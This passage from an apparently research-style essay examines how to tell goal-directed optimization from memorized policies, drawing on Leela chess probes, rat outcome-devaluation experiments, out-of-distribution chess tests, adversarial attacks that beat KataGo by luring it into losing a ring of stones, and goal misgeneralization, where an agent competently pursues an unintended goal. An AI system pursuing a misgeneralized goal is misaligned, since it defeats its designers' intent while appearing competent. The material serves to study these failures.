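These positions probably never came up in training. In those that did, playing safe must usually have been right, since the last layer adds almost 600 rating points overall. A player who is unsure of a calculation has good reason to be cautious. If a sacrifice either wins or loses the game and a quiet move has an expected score of 0.6, the sacrifice is worth playing only if it works more than 60% of the time. The network may be applying something like this rule in positions where its look-ahead was right. But the value output rates the correct move higher, so the network could recognize the better position, at least when given another pass to evaluate it.

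Other Leela networks also forget puzzles, but the causal tests cover only this one. In this network, which does look ahead and has a correct training target, the gap on these puzzles comes largely from a preference for safe moves.

### Using probes to divide the gap

The network failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles in the standard set. Steering recovered 519 of them: 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, which had been solved at some layer, and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the failures were forgotten puzzles and about 690 were not. All 1,140 count equally toward the agreement gap, although the logit lens suggests that the solution was the preferred move at some layer in roughly 40% of them. Luck must account for some of these cases.

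This could help apply Everitt and colleagues' measure to a chess network that runs once per move, since solutions decoded from the intermediate layers would give an estimate of ability separate from performance. The estimate would also need causal tests to exclude moves that ranked highest in a layer by chance, or information the network does not use.

Probes can only detect what researchers think to look for, so a failed probe is weak evidence that something is missing. They can also misrepresent what a network uses. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had mixed the path channels with others that merely correlated with the plan. Editing the planned direction through the path channels changed the player's move 53% of the time, compared with 21% through a probe.

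Measuring the gap with different amounts of computation gives more information about the mechanism. The Sokoban network solves more levels when it can wait before moving, whereas a fixed table would gain nothing from extra time. This behavior alone suggests that the network improves its answer step by step, and the probes then show that it is improving a plan. Researchers can't use this test on a network like Leela's, which always runs the same 15 layers.

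Evidence that a network looks ahead does not show what goal the look-ahead serves. A network trained to lose at chess as fast as possible would also have to represent future moves and use information about them to choose its current move. Probes for future moves might work equally well on that network and on one trained to win.

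## Changing the objective or the situation

A system that maximizes reward and one that remembers the best action for each case have the same amortization gap as long as the cases and rewards stay the same. Changing either can make their gaps differ.

The three actions in the earlier state were worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0. If these values are reversed to 0, 0.9 and 1.0, policy A still picks the first two actions equally often, and policy B still picks the first 90% of the time and the third 10%. The table adds a policy that always takes the first action and an explicit optimizer that receives the new values.

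| | Policy A | Policy B | Always the first action | Explicit optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap index before the change | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected return after the change | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gap index after the change | −0.5 | −1.45 | −1.73 | 1 |

Before the change, the optimizer and the policy that always takes the first action both had perfect scores. Afterwards, the optimizer still has a perfect score, but the policy has the worst possible one. The optimizer succeeds only because it receives the new values. Without them, it would also keep choosing the first action.

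### Giving a trained policy a new objective

Marino and colleagues trace the difference to what each system receives as input. Their one-pass network for controlling simulated robots computes

λ = f_φ(s),

where s is the state and λ stands for the mean and variance of each motor command. The objective J shaped the weights φ during training, but it doesn't appear in the formula. If J changes afterwards, the output stays the same. Their iterative network also receives the gradient of J:

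λ ← f_φ(s, λ, ∇_λ J).

A new objective has a new gradient, so the network can respond to it without retraining.

They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. An iterative network had learned using value estimates from a Q-network trained on experience. When they switched to estimates based on a learned model of the robot's movements, the iterative network immediately performed as well as an agent that had used the model-based estimates all along.

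But the reward was the same in both cases, so the network was following a new estimate of the same objective. Rewarding the robot for running backwards would have been a more direct test. Even if the network passed, the goal would be in the value estimates someone supplied, and the network would be a general tool for pursuing them.

The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues that score every legal move could be given a new objective in a similar way. They would play to lose if the move with the lowest estimated winning chance were always chosen, though only crudely, because the estimates are based on sensible play afterwards. The network that learned only Stockfish's preferred moves can't be changed this way.

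Another option is to give the policy its goal g as an input, making it π(a|s,g). Starace (2023) gave agents descriptions of their tasks in ordinary language to make them more likely to learn the intended goal, as cited by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Language models similarly receive goals in their prompts.

A policy that takes its goal as an input can switch goals at once and still be fully amortized, since training can cover many goals as well as many states. For noughts and crosses, someone could write one table of moves for winning and another for losing, then use the one that matches the requested goal. Following a requested goal is therefore better evidence of optimization when the goal is unlike any in training.

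### Food that an animal no longer wants

Psychologists have used a changed-objective test on animals since at least the early 1980s. The test, called outcome devaluation, asks whether an animal stops working for food it no longer wants. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a typical experiment:

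1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet.
2. The experimenters make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill of them or by pairing them with illness.
3. The rats get access to the lever again, but no pellets arrive, so they can't learn anything new about the result of pressing it.

Moderately trained rats press a lever for food much less once they no longer want the food, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. Psychologists call the first behavior goal-directed and the second habitual. More practice normally brings a policy closer to optimal, but in these rats it weakened the link between the behavior and its goal.

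Daw and colleagues explain the results with two systems in the brain. One searches a tree of consequences, much like a chess program. The other stores, or caches, a single estimate of the reward that will eventually follow each action in each situation. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, so both systems value pressing the lever at 1. If the pellet's value falls to 0, the tree search gives pressing a value of 0, because pressing leads to a pellet that is now worth nothing. The cached value stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever, gets the pellet and learns from the result, which the test prevents.

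In their model, either tree search or cached values control the choice, depending on which is less uncertain about an action's value. Tree search makes good use of limited experience, but every step of the search adds some error that practice doesn't remove. Cached values take longer to learn but need no calculation. Tree search therefore controls most choices early in training, and cached values can take over later.

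In simulations, the cache system took over pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not entering the magazine, which is one step away. With two actions and two foods, there was less experience of each, and the tree system stayed in control. Rats show the same pattern, although the evidence about entering the magazine is weaker. Injuries to different brain areas also affect the two systems differently. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still respond to devaluation after extensive training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex don't respond to it even after moderate training.

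Daw and colleagues stress that both systems pursue the same ends, and that the cache can be the better way to reach them. The cache is a kind of amortized policy. A small gap measured during training would not show which system was in control, though a defender of the goal reading could still say that the habit serves the rat's goal as long as the rat wants the food.

Other researchers reject the idea that habits are cached values. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that learning from reward depends entirely on the value of past outcomes, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes. On this view, an animal can form a habit just by repeating an action.

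Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a mechanism for this in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. In one part of the striatum, the release of dopamine tracked how unexpected the mouse's movement was, given the sound. It did not respond significantly to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers triggered dopamine release there as mice made a particular choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds.

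In their computer model, a learner with only this signal could not learn the task, because it kept repeating its own random choices. A second learner, driven by reward, had to find the right responses first. The repetition-based learner then stored them and gradually took over. An apprentice network does something similar when it learns an expert's chosen moves without learning their value. A network that estimates the value of every move is more like the cache, though both kinds of network would fail the devaluation test.

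An action that fails the test might still have a goal. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, survey several rival accounts. In one, people choose a whole sequence of actions, such as making tea, to reach a goal, and the steps then follow automatically. In another, every action serves current goals, but one of those goals is to act quickly and easily, which favors well-practiced actions. If the second account is right, someone who persists with a habit may be doing so to save effort.

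### Unfamiliar chess

In chess, the situation can change while the goal stays the same. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move, using the data of Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested the network on such positions and on others absent from its training data. The program did not restrict the network to legal moves.

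| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented boards with 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

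A pure table of positions would not contain most of these boards. The network has learned general rules about how pieces move, and on puzzles its choices are almost as good with unfamiliar combinations of pieces as with familiar ones. On the invented boards it still usually makes legal moves but almost never chooses Stockfish's move.

The low agreement in Chess960 is harder to interpret because the variant shuffles the pieces on the back rank and many first moves are about equally good, so a sensible move often differs from Stockfish's. Complete games give a clearer comparison. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the network and five weakened settings of Stockfish. The network rated about 105 Elo points above the average of its opponents in standard chess and about 132 points below it in Chess960. Shuffling the pieces therefore lowered the network's rating by nearly 240 points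 relative to programs that search.

On Lichess, by contrast, the network's rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suspect that human players also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides. How much the network loses from a change of situation therefore depends on the opponent, as the search gap does.

A variant called Horde changes Black's goal. White has 36 pawns and no king and must checkmate Black as usual, while Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Standard Stockfish cannot play Horde because Black's objective is not checkmate, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports variants. The network finished last in this tournament.

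As White, the network won 31 of 250 games. The results table in Mészáros and colleagues' paper implies that it won 45 of 250 as Black. They report 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colors. They also say that the network plays better with the new goal than with the unfamiliar army. But Black won about 61% of the games between the other programs, so the network's slightly better record as Black probably comes from having the easier side. Because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, a network that kept playing for its old goal would still win some of these games.

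### Go programs that lose to bad players

A change of situation can also be as small as an unusual opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, which learns much as AlphaZero does and was the strongest freely available Go program at the time. Training the attacking program took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

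| KataGo's search per move | Games | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

In normal games, KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search helps, but it evaluates positions with KataGo's value network, which misjudges the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

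The search gap in win rate against this opponent is only 2.7 percentage points at 4,096 visits, because both versions share a blind spot and play terribly.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where this attack was under way. The original attack then almost stopped working, but after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo with 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack kept succeeding as the defensive training continued. One won 65% of its games against a network from December 2023 with 4,096 visits, and another won 56% against a network from May 2024 with 65,536 visits.

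These losses are weak evidence that KataGo has no goal of winning, because a player who strongly wanted to win but believed the ring was safe would make the same moves. The losses are better evidence that a policy can be excellent on average and still have large gaps in situations that its own training games rarely reach.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2018 distinction between two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. It may become incompetent, or it may competently pursue a goal that its designers didn't intend. The second is called goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a video-game agent that got a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the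 end instead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent can have almost no gap in training. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. With the same policy and reward, it loses about 0.89 on average if the cheese is elsewhere in 99% of later mazes and ignoring it there lowers the return by 0.9.

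Their second theorem concerns regret, the value gap measured against perfect play. It uses the policy's regret in the maze where it does worst, rather than its average over a fixed set of mazes. A perfect mouse that can see the whole maze has no regret in any maze. If another mouse's largest regret is at most ε, its average regret is also at most ε for any mixture of the mazes, including one where the cheese is never in the corner.

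A small gap in the worst case is therefore much stronger evidence than a small average gap, but it is also much harder to establish. The theorem covers only the mazes the designers included and assumes the reward is correct in all of them. In experiments, training methods that search for mazes with high regret produced the intended behavior more reliably than training on random mazes, but they still sometimes failed. In Go, KataGo's regret is small in ordinary games and very large in games with a ring, and nobody can check every position.

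The second kind of failure implies that a fixed network can have something like a goal outside its training data. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for such goals in 108 agents. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes. Most then trained again with another object as the goal. Brown and Young put the trained agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

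They tested whether an agent's choices fit a single score for each object, with

P(A before B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

No set of scores for the objects could fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than color. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between pairs of objects, so the accurate predictions are fairly good evidence of stable preferences, at least on a behavioral definition. The agents might still just be heading for whatever most resembles a familiar target.

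Most of these mazes also had no correct choice, because the training reward did not cover them, so a gap can't be calculated. The test shows which objects attract an agent, while a gap measures how well the agent reaches an object that someone else has chosen.

### A system with only one goal

A system devoted to a single goal would not take up a new one. Someone who cares only about winning at chess won't start playing to lose just because an experimenter reverses the scoring, and their refusal isn't evidence that they never wanted to win. Similarly, standard Stockfish is an explicit optimizer on any definition, but it can't pursue Black's objective in Horde because its programmers built it to seek checkmate. The policy that always takes the first of three actions could also still be pursuing the old reward.

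This is a serious objection to using a changed objective as a test for goals. Success is informative, at least when the objective is unlike those in training, but failure could mean either that the agent has no goal or that it is still pursuing an earlier one. Brown and Young's agents show that the second explanation is realistic. After an agent learned to seek a new object, it was often still somewhat attracted to features of its first goal, even if the new object didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agent came to value the new object's other feature less than it otherwise would have. An agent that only partly adopts a new objective may therefore be acting on an earlier one.

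Outcome devaluation is less open to the objection because the experimenters change what the rat wants, for example by feeding it, rather than expecting a hungry rat to stop caring about food. Most trained policies have no equivalent of feeding, since the objective affects their behavior only through weights that are now fixed.

An experimenter can instead keep the goal fixed and change how to reach it. Drummond and Niv (2020) describe two predictions of the theory that animals act on knowledge of what their actions produce. A rat should press a lever less if it stops wanting the food, and also if pressing stops producing the food. In the second case, a rat that still wants food has a reason to adapt. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, the model of Daw and colleagues predicts that extensive training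 reduces sensitivity to both changes.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If retraining counts as adapting, almost any network trained by reinforcement learning could qualify, so a test of the finished policy has to keep the weights fixed.

Suppose each action in the three-action example is a button that delivers a prize. The prizes are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and someone swaps the first and third while the system watches. Policies A and B score −0.5 and −1.45, the same as when the values were reversed. But keeping the old goal can no longer explain these scores, because a system pursuing the best prize would switch to the third button.

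Moving the cheese changes the situation but not the objective, and so does shuffling the starting pieces in Chess960. The same is true of playing White in Horde, since White still has to give checkmate. Playing Black in Horde changes the objective too, because Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces.

A system can fail these tests while keeping its goal if it can't detect the change or isn't capable enough to handle it. An explicit optimizer that wasn't shown the swap would also press the wrong button. The fairest comparison is with an optimizer that has the same goal and the same information. In Chess960, where the pieces start in different places, Stockfish's search still worked and the network did worse relative to it, at least partly because the network relied on what it had learned about the usual setup. KataGo lost nearly every game against the ring attack even with 4,096 visits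 of search, so its losses without search can't be attributed to the lack of an explicit optimizer.
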